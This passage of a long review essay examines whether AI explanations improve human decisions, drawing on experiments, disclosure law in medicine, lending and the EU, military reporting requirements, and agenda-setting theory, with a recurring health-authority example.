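| People with AI and explanations, against people with AI only | Haag, 2026 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

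The standardised difference is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means the average person with AI and explanations scores higher than about 70% of people working alone. A difference of 0.09 means that person scores higher than about 54% of people who had only the AI's prediction, where 50% would mean no benefit.

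The large gain in Haag's analyses therefore comes almost entirely from the prediction. The explanation itself contributes 0.09 in both papers, with an interval that includes zero in the smaller paper and just excludes it in the larger one. In the larger paper, however, Haag found that the worst-designed studies reported the biggest benefits. Without the four studies at high risk of bias, the estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

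The two teams also used different methods. Haag compared groups within the same experiment who saw the same AI with or without explanations, which is the more direct test. Vaccaro and colleagues compared conditions with and without explanations across many tasks, where a small benefit could easily go unnoticed. Their results are compatible if the usual kinds of explanation add very little.

Haag's results are discouraging for counterfactual explanations, which name the smallest change that would alter a prediction. Their average effect on accuracy was −0.02, compared with 0.11 for scores showing how much each feature contributed and 0.07 for similar examples, though the differences between types could easily be due to chance. Haag also counted as counterfactual some explanations that list facts that would keep the prediction the same. These are closer to sufficient reasons, so the average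 may hide a difference between the two. The studies measured only how accurately people classified cases, not whether a refused loan applicant benefits from knowing what to change.

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate, so each had a chance to correct the other. People did better with the AI, but adding explanations didn't help them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

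Whether people should overrule an AI depends on who is better at the task. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people alone correctly classified 55% of hotel reviews as real or fake, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. With photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

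Guo and colleagues found a similar loss when they analysed data on people judging whether videos were genuine. The AI's predictions captured about 65% of what an ideal reasoner could have gained from all the information available, while people's own decisions captured about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their decisions captured only about 30%.

A machine that has processed every trial report will usually have better information about the evidence than the health authority, so the authority is in the same position as the people judging hotel reviews. The authority should probably overrule the machine mainly on matters where it knows more, such as its own hospitals or how much a failed treatment would matter to it.

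### Learning when to trust the machine

Explanations may have looked weak partly because people had no chance to learn from them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. A typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never told them the right answers. Only ten papers included any groups that received such feedback.

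Groups that saw explanations but got no feedback scored 0.31 standardised units below people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. Groups that got both explanations and feedback scored 0.30 above that baseline. Feedback made no clear difference to groups that saw no explanations. A plausible reason for this pattern is that feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers.

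This result is promising, but only 24 comparisons included both explanations and feedback, and the interval for their average runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

If the pattern holds, it matters how soon a decision-maker finds out whether a decision was right. A radiologist who learns each patient's biopsy result within days could gradually discover when to trust an explanation, but an authority that adopts one treatment and waits five years for the results could not.

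### Fake reviews and positive reviews

An explanation also can't help people who already know what it contains. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues used this idea to work out why explanations had helped in an earlier experiment where people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, but not in one by Bansal and colleagues, where people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive.

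People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of what an ideal reasoner could have gained from the text, so explanations had plenty of room to help. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when the software highlighted the words that most influenced the AI, and by 8 points when people saw two similar reviews instead.

Most people can already tell whether a review is positive, and four kinds of explanation, including some by experts, changed accuracy at this task by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues calculate that these explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. They argue that researchers could have predicted the failure before running the experiment.

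Highlighting randomly chosen words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points, which fits this account less well. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making people read more carefully. The interval for random highlights (3 to 10 points) overlaps with the one for real highlights (7 to 13), so much of the benefit of real highlights may have come from the same effect.

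Guo and colleagues also knew how both experiments had turned out before they analysed them. A stricter test would be to predict the outcome of a new experiment. Their practical advice is still sensible and easy to follow. They suggest having people make some decisions without explanations first, then choosing explanations that supply what those people missed. The health authority could do this by asking its staff to judge past treatments whose results it knows.

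### Highlighting what people lack

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues tried to direct people to the information they were missing. They recruited 421 Americans to guess the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, and paid them more for accurate guesses. Each participant first guessed the prices of 12 houses, described by six features, without help. They then saw the same houses with an AI model's predictions and could revise their guesses.

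The researchers disguised two of the six features. They renamed the year of remodelling "Feature X" and the rating of materials and finish "Feature Y", and changed the scales of both, so people could make little use of them. One AI model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's data so that both models had an average error of about 14%. The six-feature model could still help people more, because it used two features that they could barely use themselves.

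Some participants saw only the model's prediction. A second group also saw how many dollars each feature added to or subtracted from the prediction, as calculated by the SHAP method. A third group saw the same amounts, with highlights on the features that gave the model information people tend to miss. The researchers had identified these features using unaided guesses collected from other people beforehand.

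With the six-feature model, people who saw only the prediction reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding the scores made no real difference (5.88 points). Adding the highlights increased the reduction to 6.94 points, an extra improvement of about one percentage point, or $2,000 on a $200,000 house.

With the four-feature model, people who saw highlights reduced their error by 5.31 points. The average across all three groups with that model was 5.96, so the other two groups averaged about 6.3 if the groups were of similar size. The highlights seem to have made people slightly less accurate when the model had little to add. They may have led people to give extra weight to things they had already considered, such as the age of the house.

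That is useful evidence against the idea that any highlighting helps, although a group with random highlights would have tested it more directly.

Guo and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept because they chose which information participants would lack. Real doctors and officials may lack information that is much harder to identify, and may know things that aren't available to the model. The experiment also didn't shorten the explanation, since everyone who saw highlights also saw the scores for all six features. It supports highlighting the information people lack, but the proposal would also remove the rest.

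### Explaining only the difference

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations that leave things out. Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for each of several fictional people. One of them, Natalie, is 62 and retired, does little exercise, enjoys indoor group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates.

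The ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates: it is gentle enough for Natalie, it serves both her goals, and she can do it indoors in a group. The contrastive explanation first tells participants that many people would choose resistance training, then that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does much more for flexibility. It leaves out everything on which the model rates the two equally, which is consistent with Lipton's Difference Condition.

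To predict the mistake people would make, the researchers trained a model on the choices earlier participants made without help. The contrast was the most popular answer that differed from the AI's. They also tested contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise and with the participant's own first answer.

Each of the 628 participants in the final analysis answered five questions alone, then 14 with or without the AI depending on their group, then five more alone. The last five measured what they had learned. The table shows four of the five groups, with scores adjusted for how well people did at the start.

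| What people received | Correct during the 14 questions | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | 32% |
| AI with the ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| AI with a contrast to the predicted mistake | 56% | 47% |
| AI with a contrast to the person's own answer | 57% | 43% |

People learned significantly more from the explanation that contrasted the AI's answer with a predicted mistake than from the ordinary explanation, scoring about 0.4 questions higher out of five. Their accuracy while using the AI was about the same, though the data don't rule out a small loss. This is encouraging for the proposal, because people lost little or nothing when the explanation left out reasons that applied to both options.

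People shown contrasts with a random exercise scored 41% afterwards. That suggests it matters whether the machine predicts the right mistake, but the difference from 47% was not quite statistically significant. Contrasting the recommendation with people's own answers removes the need to guess what they were thinking, but it didn't teach significantly more than the ordinary explanation. People who received these contrasts also felt less competent and less in control.

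The AI answered 10 of the 14 questions correctly (71%), and no group using it did as well. When the AI was wrong, people using it chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone on the same questions. They copied its wrong answer 58% of the time, whether they saw the ordinary explanation or the contrast with a predicted mistake.

The design of the experiment may have made these mistakes especially hard to catch. Whenever the AI was wrong, the researchers had it recommend the most popular wrong answer and contrast it with a less popular wrong one, so the right answer never appeared in the comparison. In real use, the answer people would have given on their own will sometimes be right when the AI is wrong, and seeing it might remind them to stick with it. Buçinca and colleagues mention another experiment, on checking facts with a language model, in which showing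 people arguments for and against a claim made them less likely to accept the model's mistakes.

It is also unclear how long the learning lasts, because the final questions came in the same session. The participants were paid online volunteers, and experts may have less to learn. After seeing contrasts with the predicted mistake, people who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking got 52% right, compared with 42% for those who scored low, so a professional who dislikes considering alternatives might gain little.

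A contrastive brief for the health authority would begin with the mistake its staff are most likely to make. If they tend to reject new treatments after one bad report, the machine could describe that tendency and explain why the other evidence outweighs the report.

### When the shortest explanation is too short

Even if a brief contains everything an ideal reasoner would need, it may be too short for an ordinary reader. Guo and colleagues found signs of this in a test based on auditing AI models. They trained one model on online comments that included toxic ones and another on comments that did not. The reader had to work out whether a given model had been trained on toxic comments.

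Readers received a text and one to five features of the model's internal activity while it processed that text. The researchers found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The first three features were enough for an ideal reasoner to capture about 96% of what anyone could gain from the available information, and adding more would help almost nothing.

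A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for the human readers. Its accuracy didn't improve with one or two features, but it improved by 2 percentage points with three, 3 points with four and 4 points with five. The fourth and fifth features therefore doubled the improvement, although in theory they were nearly worthless.

The extra features may have helped by repeating the message of the first three in a form that was easier to recognise. People often benefit from an example after a rule, or from a second piece of evidence for the same conclusion. Removing everything redundant would remove these aids as well. Human readers may not behave like Qwen3-14B, though. Even with five features, the model missed most of the possible gain, so training readers to interpret the features might help more than adding a sixth.

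The authority could choose a length for its briefs by giving staff versions with three, five and ten findings on past treatments and comparing their decisions. It could reasonably start with the shortest brief that is logically sufficient, but there is no reason to assume that this brief would lead to the best decisions.

### Asking for information that cannot matter

Anthony Bastardi and Eldar Shafir showed in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information* (1998) that people sometimes ask for information that should make no difference to their decision, and then let it sway them. Letting readers ask for more is therefore an imperfect safeguard against a brief that is too short.

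In one experiment, participants imagined they were loan officers. The applicant had a good job and a solid credit history but had failed to pay a $5,000 credit card debt for three months. Most participants rejected the application. Another group read that the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000, and that they could wait to find out which. Most of them waited. When they learned it was $5,000, most approved the loan.

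Both groups ended up with the same facts about the applicant. Someone who would refuse a loan over a $5,000 debt should also refuse it over a $25,000 debt, so learning which amount is correct has no value to them. But people who waited to find out treated the amount as important, and $5,000 seemed like good news compared with $25,000.

The health authority could make the same mistake. Suppose its staff ask the machine whether a small regional trial had 40 patients or 400, although they should adopt the treatment either way. If the answer is 40, they may be disappointed and refuse a treatment they would have adopted if they hadn't asked.

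This is a good argument for leaving out findings that can't change the decision, but a weaker one for refusing to reveal them on request, since the reader may know something that makes the question relevant. It might be better for the machine to answer, but first explain why neither result would change its recommendation. The staff could then object, and would be less likely to read too much into the answer. This would be easy to test with the loan example.

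### Whether people can check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) offers a different diagnosis of the disappointing results. It argues that an explanation helps people make better decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's recommendation. A route drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it reaches the exit. A list of the features that influenced a prediction usually doesn't, because the reader can't tell from the list whether the prediction is correct.

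Guo and colleagues reply that this is too narrow. An explanation can be useful because of how it relates to other things the reader knows. For instance, a warning that the AI is unreliable on certain patients can help a doctor even though it doesn't verify any recommendation.

The experiments support this reply. In the house-price study, participants couldn't check how the model had used Feature X because they didn't know what Feature X was. The highlights still helped, probably by showing people where the model had information they lacked. People could easily check an explanation of why a book review was positive by reading the review, but the explanation didn't help because they could already do the task.

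Verifiability still matters when the reader has reason to distrust the machine. A highlighted table row helps only if whoever chose it was competent and honest. If the authority's machine reports that the main trial counted some patients twice, staff can look up those patients in the trial's records. The feedback that Berger and colleagues studied is a slower kind of verification, which tests the machine's record over many decisions.

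### Experts at work

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Experts can check an explanation against more knowledge, so they may benefit more from one.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports experiments with experts doing tasks from their own fields. Some saw only an AI's predictions, while others also saw heatmaps, which use colour to show what the AI was responding to. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them. A heatmap shows an expert where to look, and the expert can then judge what is there, so being able to check the AI's answer may have helped. The ratio alone doesn't show how many errors the heatmaps prevented, because a fall from 5% to 1% and a fall from 50% to 10% are both five-fold reductions.

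Many decisions don't hinge on one thing. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines how intensive care doctors treat sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. They must decide how much fluid to give, when to give drugs that raise blood pressure, and when to remove excess fluid, and guidelines don't settle these questions for every patient. Researchers have built AI systems that recommend treatments, but according to the paper, hospitals have not adopted them, partly because the advice doesn't fit how doctors make these decisions.

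The researchers designed eight kinds of information an AI could provide, instead of testing only recommendations. These included what was unusual about a patient and what other doctors had done in similar cases. One display predicted whether the patient would need a further drug under whichever plan the doctor selected. They interviewed six intensive care teams and asked 25 doctors to think aloud while using the displays to make decisions about complicated cases.

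Doctors valued information that added to what they already knew and fitted the decision they were making. They welcomed it most where they had real discretion, rather than on routine steps. Some of it led them to consider another treatment, and some helped them resolve contradictory signs. This is close to what the proposal would predict, although a display that makes someone reconsider can be useful even if they keep their original plan.

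The study examined how doctors reasoned and what they found useful, but not whether their patients would do better. Other research on what people like has the same limitation. Ahn and colleagues asked members of the public to rate six styles of explanation in written scenarios, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis, and found that preferences depended on the person and the situation. In the exercise experiment, people's sense of their own competence did not correlate with how much they learned. A hospital choosing between displays should therefore test them on cases with known outcomes as well as ask its doctors which they prefer.

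## Rules in law, medicine and the military for disclosing only what matters

Most of the experiments on explanations lasted one session and used paid volunteers, but doctors, lenders and military staffs have worked for decades under rules about what to tell people and what to leave out. Nobody assigned these rules at random, so they are weak evidence on whether selective explanations improve decisions, but better evidence of what goes wrong when people use such explanations every day.

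### Risks that would matter to a patient

Most American courts once required doctors to mention a risk only if other doctors in the area customarily did. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected this rule in *Canterbury v Spence*, a 1972 case about a young man who became paralysed after a back operation. The judges reasoned that patients have a right to decide what happens to their bodies, so doctors must tell them what they need to know to make that decision.

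The court required doctors to disclose material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable patient in the same situation would probably give weight to the "risk or cluster of risks" when deciding. The court thought that describing every risk was unrealistic and usually unnecessary. The word "cluster" covers cases like the health authority's two trial reports, which matter only together. Doctors may leave out dangers that most people know about, such as infection, and any that the patient has already discovered, so what they disclose complements what the patient already knows.

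Doctors have a duty to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable patient would weigh. To win compensation, a patient must prove that an undisclosed risk was material, that it happened and caused harm, and that it was pivotal, meaning that disclosing it would have led to a decision against the treatment.

The duty covers more than the proposal to tell people only what would change their decision, and with good reason. The doctor has to speak before the patient decides, without knowing exactly how much this patient fears paralysis or how much pain they can live with. Even afterwards, it is hard to tell what would have changed the decision. The court distrusted patients' own testimony about this because they give it after the injury and may be bitter.

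The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, and there was a 9 to 10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not tell her about this risk. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities.

British courts had previously judged a doctor's silence mainly by whether it was accepted medical practice. The Supreme Court objected that this would excuse differences in disclosure that came only from how much doctors respected their patients. It adopted the reasonable-patient test and added that a doctor must also disclose a risk if they know, or should know, that the particular patient would likely consider it significant.

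Montgomery's doctor testified that she usually did not mention the risk because most diabetic women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. An adviser who wants a particular decision, as she did, has the most reason to hide the facts that would change it, so a rule about disclosing what matters also needs someone to enforce it.

The Supreme Court said the doctor could recommend a vaginal birth, but only after making sure Montgomery knew the considerations for and against each option. Doctors may withhold a risk if hearing about it would seriously damage the patient's health. Neither court allowed a doctor to withhold a risk just because the patient might refuse the treatment the doctor preferred.

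The outcome also depended on how the courts defined the risk. The lower courts asked whether Montgomery would have chosen a caesarean if she had known about the chance of grave injury to her baby. That chance was about 1 in 500 for a nerve injury to the arm and much lower for cerebral palsy or death. The trial judge decided that she would not have chosen a caesarean. The Supreme Court asked about the risk of the baby's shoulders getting stuck, which is an emergency in itself and can require traumatic procedures for the mother. That risk was about 1 in 10, and the doctor's own evidence suggested that Montgomery would have asked for a caesarean if she had known about it.

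A machine that lists considerations has to divide them up too. Ten complications that each affect 1% of patients may all look too rare to mention, although together they could affect 10%.

Under guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, a doctor must mention a serious outcome even if it is very unlikely, and a minor one if it is common. The Supreme Court refused to reduce materiality to percentages, because it also depends on the alternatives and on what the patient hopes to gain. The court admitted that this would make lawsuits less predictable, but accepted that in order to protect patients.

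The court also wanted doctors to have a conversation with their patients. Doctors do not fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely collecting a signature, and they need not discuss risks with someone who has made clear they would rather not. But patients may remember little of even a good conversation. Researchers who question patients after they have consented often find that many cannot recall the main risks.

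### Four reasons for refusing a loan

American lenders have had to give principal reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* describes the requirement as a way to make lending decisions more transparent and help protect applicants from discrimination.

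The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, explains the duty in an official comment on its lending rules, *Comment for 1002.9*. The comment sets no number of reasons but suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It also requires lenders to include every principal reason. Lenders can do both only if refusals rarely have more than four principal reasons, which may not be true when a model adds up hundreds of small factors. The notices stay short because the regulator expects them to, however many facts the model uses.

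The comments describe two acceptable ways for a lender to find the reasons behind a score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average. Lenders may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

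Suppose a lender requires 100 points and an applicant has 75. The table shows how the applicant compares with other people on four factors.

| Factor | Applicant | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Existing debt | 20 | 33 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 10 | 19 | 19 |
| Length of residence | 15 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 75 | 102 | 120 |

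Existing debt is the main reason under the first method, with a gap of 13 points, followed by payment history with a gap of 10. Payment history comes first under the second method, with a gap of 20. Neither list is a counterfactual explanation, because if the applicant raised the scores for both factors to the average for people who only just passed, the total would be 98 and the lender would still refuse.

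Applicants may not even learn from the notice whether a factor was too high or too low. Lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted, so they can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Applicants can probably guess that their residence was too short, but not how many years they would need. Barocas and colleagues say that principal reasons are vaguer than counterfactual explanations because lawmakers, rather than computer scientists, came up with them.

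The rule works better when one fact decides the matter. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must name the bankruptcy, which is a sufficient reason for the refusal.

American lenders have sent these notices for about half a century, as Cheon and colleagues note, but there is little evidence that they help people get credit later. The researchers' computer tests suggest that many lists of reasons would not help, though a study that followed refused applicants would give more direct evidence.

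The duty to give reasons has survived recent changes at the CFPB, but lenders have less guidance on how to meet it. The bureau withdrew 67 documents on May 12, 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* includes two that are relevant here, one on credit decisions based on complex algorithms and one on the proper use of sample forms. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the bureau did not question the content of any of the 67. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, the withdrawal is not necessarily final. Lenders that use complex models must still give accurate reasons, because the comments that require this remain in place.

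In April 2026 the bureau changed other parts of the same regulation. The changes, summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, include a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact, or harm to one group from a policy that looks neutral. None of the main changes concerns refusal notices, but this one may make the notices less useful. If they showed that a neutral-looking factor excluded far more women than men, that effect alone would no longer count as discrimination under the regulation. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued over the changes in October.

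Regulators will also see fewer reasons for refusal. The law firm Steptoe explains in *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* that a 2026 rule removed these reasons from the data lenders must report on small-business credit. A business can read its own notice, but someone would have to compare many notices to tell whether a lender gives everyone the same stock reasons.

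Colorado's law requires much longer disclosures. From January 1, 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). State rules reported in *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) also cover decisions about existing loans and specify when a company can decline a request for human review.

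The applicant with 75 points might benefit from having all the data. Suppose the lender has recorded that the applicant moved in two years ago, when they have actually lived there for twenty years, which would earn 40 points instead of 15. Correcting the record would bring the total to exactly 100 and get them the loan. The first method would never list length of residence as a reason, because the applicant scores above average on it. The lender cannot point out the error because it believes the record, but the applicant would spot it at once if they saw the record, even if they knew nothing about the model.

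### Short explanations and full records in Europe

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The firm told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found clear signs that this information was false.

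That court appointed an expert to work out what the firm should disclose. The expert wanted CK to receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The firm would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so she could check its account.

The Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what European data protection law requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard.

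The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, though the court did not require the smallest change or say how to choose among several. It left the Austrian judges to decide whether such an explanation would be enough in this case.

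CK has a separate right to see the personal data itself. The explanation is meant to help her contest the decision, while the data lets her check that the facts about her are correct. A short explanation therefore doesn't have to replace the full record.

CK had already received one explanation that seems to have been false, and a short explanation is hard to check. Dun & Bradstreet argued that disclosing more would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that a firm making this claim must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria may not deny access in every case that involves a trade secret. A regulator with access to the model could test a counterfactual explanation by changing the data and running the model again, without publishing the formula. CK would then get an explanation she can read and that someone else has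 checked.

Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade body for financial service providers less than two weeks after the ruling, to make firms aware of what the ruling meant for credit scoring. The right of access has limits. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access* describes a March 2026 ruling that firms may refuse a request if its only purpose is to obtain compensation.

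CK's right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a related right when someone makes a decision that affects them using the output of certain high-risk AI systems. They are entitled to a clear explanation of the system's role and of the "main elements" of the decision. Whoever made the decision has to judge which elements those are, much as American lenders have to judge which of their reasons are the "principal reasons".

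British guidance openly gives this choice to the organisation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists several types of explanation, including why the system reached its result, who is responsible, what data it used and whether it treats people fairly. The ICO's *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact* advises organisations to choose which types to put first according to the setting. For example, a rejected job applicant should hear about fairness, while a hospital using AI to read scans should show that the system is safe and accurate.

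The ICO accepts that these choices may suit most people but leave out something others would find useful. It therefore asks organisations to make the other relevant types of explanation available too, and to record the reasons for their choices. The health authority's machine could likewise show a short brief first and keep everything else one click away.

The ICO's *Benefits and risks* accepts that a bank shouldn't tell fraudsters exactly how it catches them, but it asks organisations to be open by default and justify each limit on what they disclose. This guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, so it may change.

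### What a commander needs to hear

A large military headquarters receives far more reports than its commander can read. American forces deal with this partly through commander's critical information requirements, a short list of what the commander must learn in time to make particular decisions. Some items concern the enemy and the surroundings, others the commander's own forces. For example, a general might plan to send reserves to a bridge if the enemy crosses the river to the north. Signs of a northern crossing would then go on the list, and staff would look for them and report them immediately, even if that meant waking the general.

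In the military, the commander who receives the information also decides what counts as relevant. Staff suggest items, and the commander approves the list. Patients and loan applicants instead depend on someone else's judgement of what matters to them. Letting the commander decide avoids the problem in Montgomery's case, where the doctor and the patient wanted different things, but it requires the commander to know in advance which decisions are coming.

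A list built around planned decisions can miss things the planners did not foresee. If the enemy starts negotiating with the town that supplies the general's fuel, staff who report only on the bridge will not tell the general. American army doctrine calls such news exceptional information, meaning information the list would have covered if someone had foreseen the need for it. Staff have to recognise it themselves, so they need to understand the commander's aims as well as the list.

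Trainers on the Joint Staff, which advises America's most senior military leaders, give similar advice based on observing headquarters at work. They say critical information requirements should help a commander understand the situation as well as make the decisions already in the plan. This matters most at senior levels, where commanders may first have to work out what the problem is. The advice rests on professional experience rather than controlled comparisons, which would be hard to run because a commander rarely finds out which unread report would have changed a decision.

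The health authority could give its machine a list of this kind. The authority might ask to hear at once if a journal retracts one of the trials, or if more than a fifth of patients relapse within a year. It should also ask to hear anything else it would have listed if it had thought of it, such as news that the only factory making the drug is about to close.

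## Who chooses the decision an explanation is built for

Someone must settle what the health authority is deciding before the authority can list what it needs to hear. Whoever does this, whether a minister, the treatment's manufacturer or the machine itself, has the power to set the agenda.

Suppose the authority could also test the treatment for a year before deciding. The test would show for certain whether the treatment works, but the delay would lower the authority's payoff by 5. Adopting now is worth 40 and perfect information is worth 20, so testing first is worth 40 + 20 − 5 = 55. If nobody lists this option, the authority adopts now and gives up 15. A brief on what the choice between adopting and keeping hinges on could be accurate and complete without mentioning the test.

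### Questions that never come up

In the 1950s, American sociologists kept finding that a small elite ran their towns, while political scientists kept finding that power was widely spread. The political scientists mostly studied important decisions and recorded who got their way. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses another kind of power, which people exercise by upholding values and rules that keep an issue from coming up. When this works, nobody makes a decision on the issue, so researchers have nothing to record.

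In one example, the political scientist Robert Dahl had studied a commission in New Haven, Connecticut, that neither started nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals, and he took this as evidence that it was virtually powerless. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the record would look the same if the commission were so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike.

Anyone auditing a machine's briefs could make Dahl's mistake. They could compare a thousand briefs with the decisions they were written for, find no errors, and learn nothing about the options that never got a brief. Nobody, including the machine's developers, has to exclude those options on purpose. Bachrach and Baratz point out that people can dominate a town without knowing it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. A machine that learned from old briefing papers would probably list the options officials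 usually consider and omit the rest.

### A ballot with two options

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows how much someone can gain by controlling the options. In its model, an official such as a school superintendent wants the largest possible budget and proposes a single figure to voters. If a majority rejects it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect.

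Suppose a typical voter wants a budget of 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The table shows the largest budget the official can get this voter to approve.

| Fallback budget | Largest budget the voter accepts |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100 |
| 80 | 120 |
| 40 | 160 |
| 0 | 200 |

When the fallback is zero, the voter accepts any budget up to 200, because spending 100 too much is no worse than spending 100 too little, and voters in the model say yes when they are indifferent between the two options. If anyone could propose a budget, 100 would beat every other figure, but the official gets 200 without lying.

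The worse the fallback, the more the official gets. Voters can therefore be better off if officials may spend some money without asking them. Romer and Rosenthal applied this to Oregon, where school districts could raise a limited sum without a vote. The limit depended on what each district had spent in 1916, and for many districts it was zero. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a limit of zero would spend more, though Romer and Rosenthal had not yet tested this. They also warned that making agencies justify their budgets from zero every few years, a popular reform at the time, could strengthen the agencies it was meant to restrain.

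If the official proposes 190 and the fallback is zero, a short explanation of the voter's choice might be "without this budget, the schools close". That is true and enough to decide the vote. The voter's preference for 100 is irrelevant because 100 isn't on the ballot. To see what has gone wrong, the voter needs to know who picked 190 and what else they could have proposed, which are facts about the ballot that an explanation about schools leaves out.

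The order of the questions can matter as much as the options. Imagine that three officials at the health authority rank its options like this:

| Official | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Adopt | Test | Keep |
| Ben | Test | Keep | Adopt |
| Chloe | Keep | Adopt | Test |

Two of the three prefer adopting to testing, two prefer testing to keeping, and two prefer keeping to adopting. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who wants to adopt would hold the vote between testing and keeping first. Testing wins that vote and then loses to adopting, which is Ben's last choice.

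Ben could prevent this by looking ahead and voting to keep in the first round, since keeping would beat adopting in the second. But a chair who expects everyone to look ahead can start with "adopt or keep" instead. Because keeping would lose to testing in the next round, Chloe then votes to adopt, and adopting wins. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, earlier theorists thought that whoever sets the agenda has almost dictatorial power over people who vote sincerely, but much less over people who vote strategically. The paper shows that the setter has more influence over strategic voters once the theory includes every type of agenda that ordinary parliamentary practice allows.

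A separate brief for each vote would not have warned Ben, because a brief on "test or keep" would leave out adopting, which is what he needs to think about.

### Honest evidence from an advocate

Someone can also steer a decision without removing any options. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow imagine a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate and must report the result truthfully. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and knows that 30% of defendants are guilty.

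If there is no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then exactly as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the judge convicts all 60. (The model assumes that the judge convicts in a tie. Flagging 29 innocent defendants instead of 30 would avoid the tie and lead to 59 convictions.)

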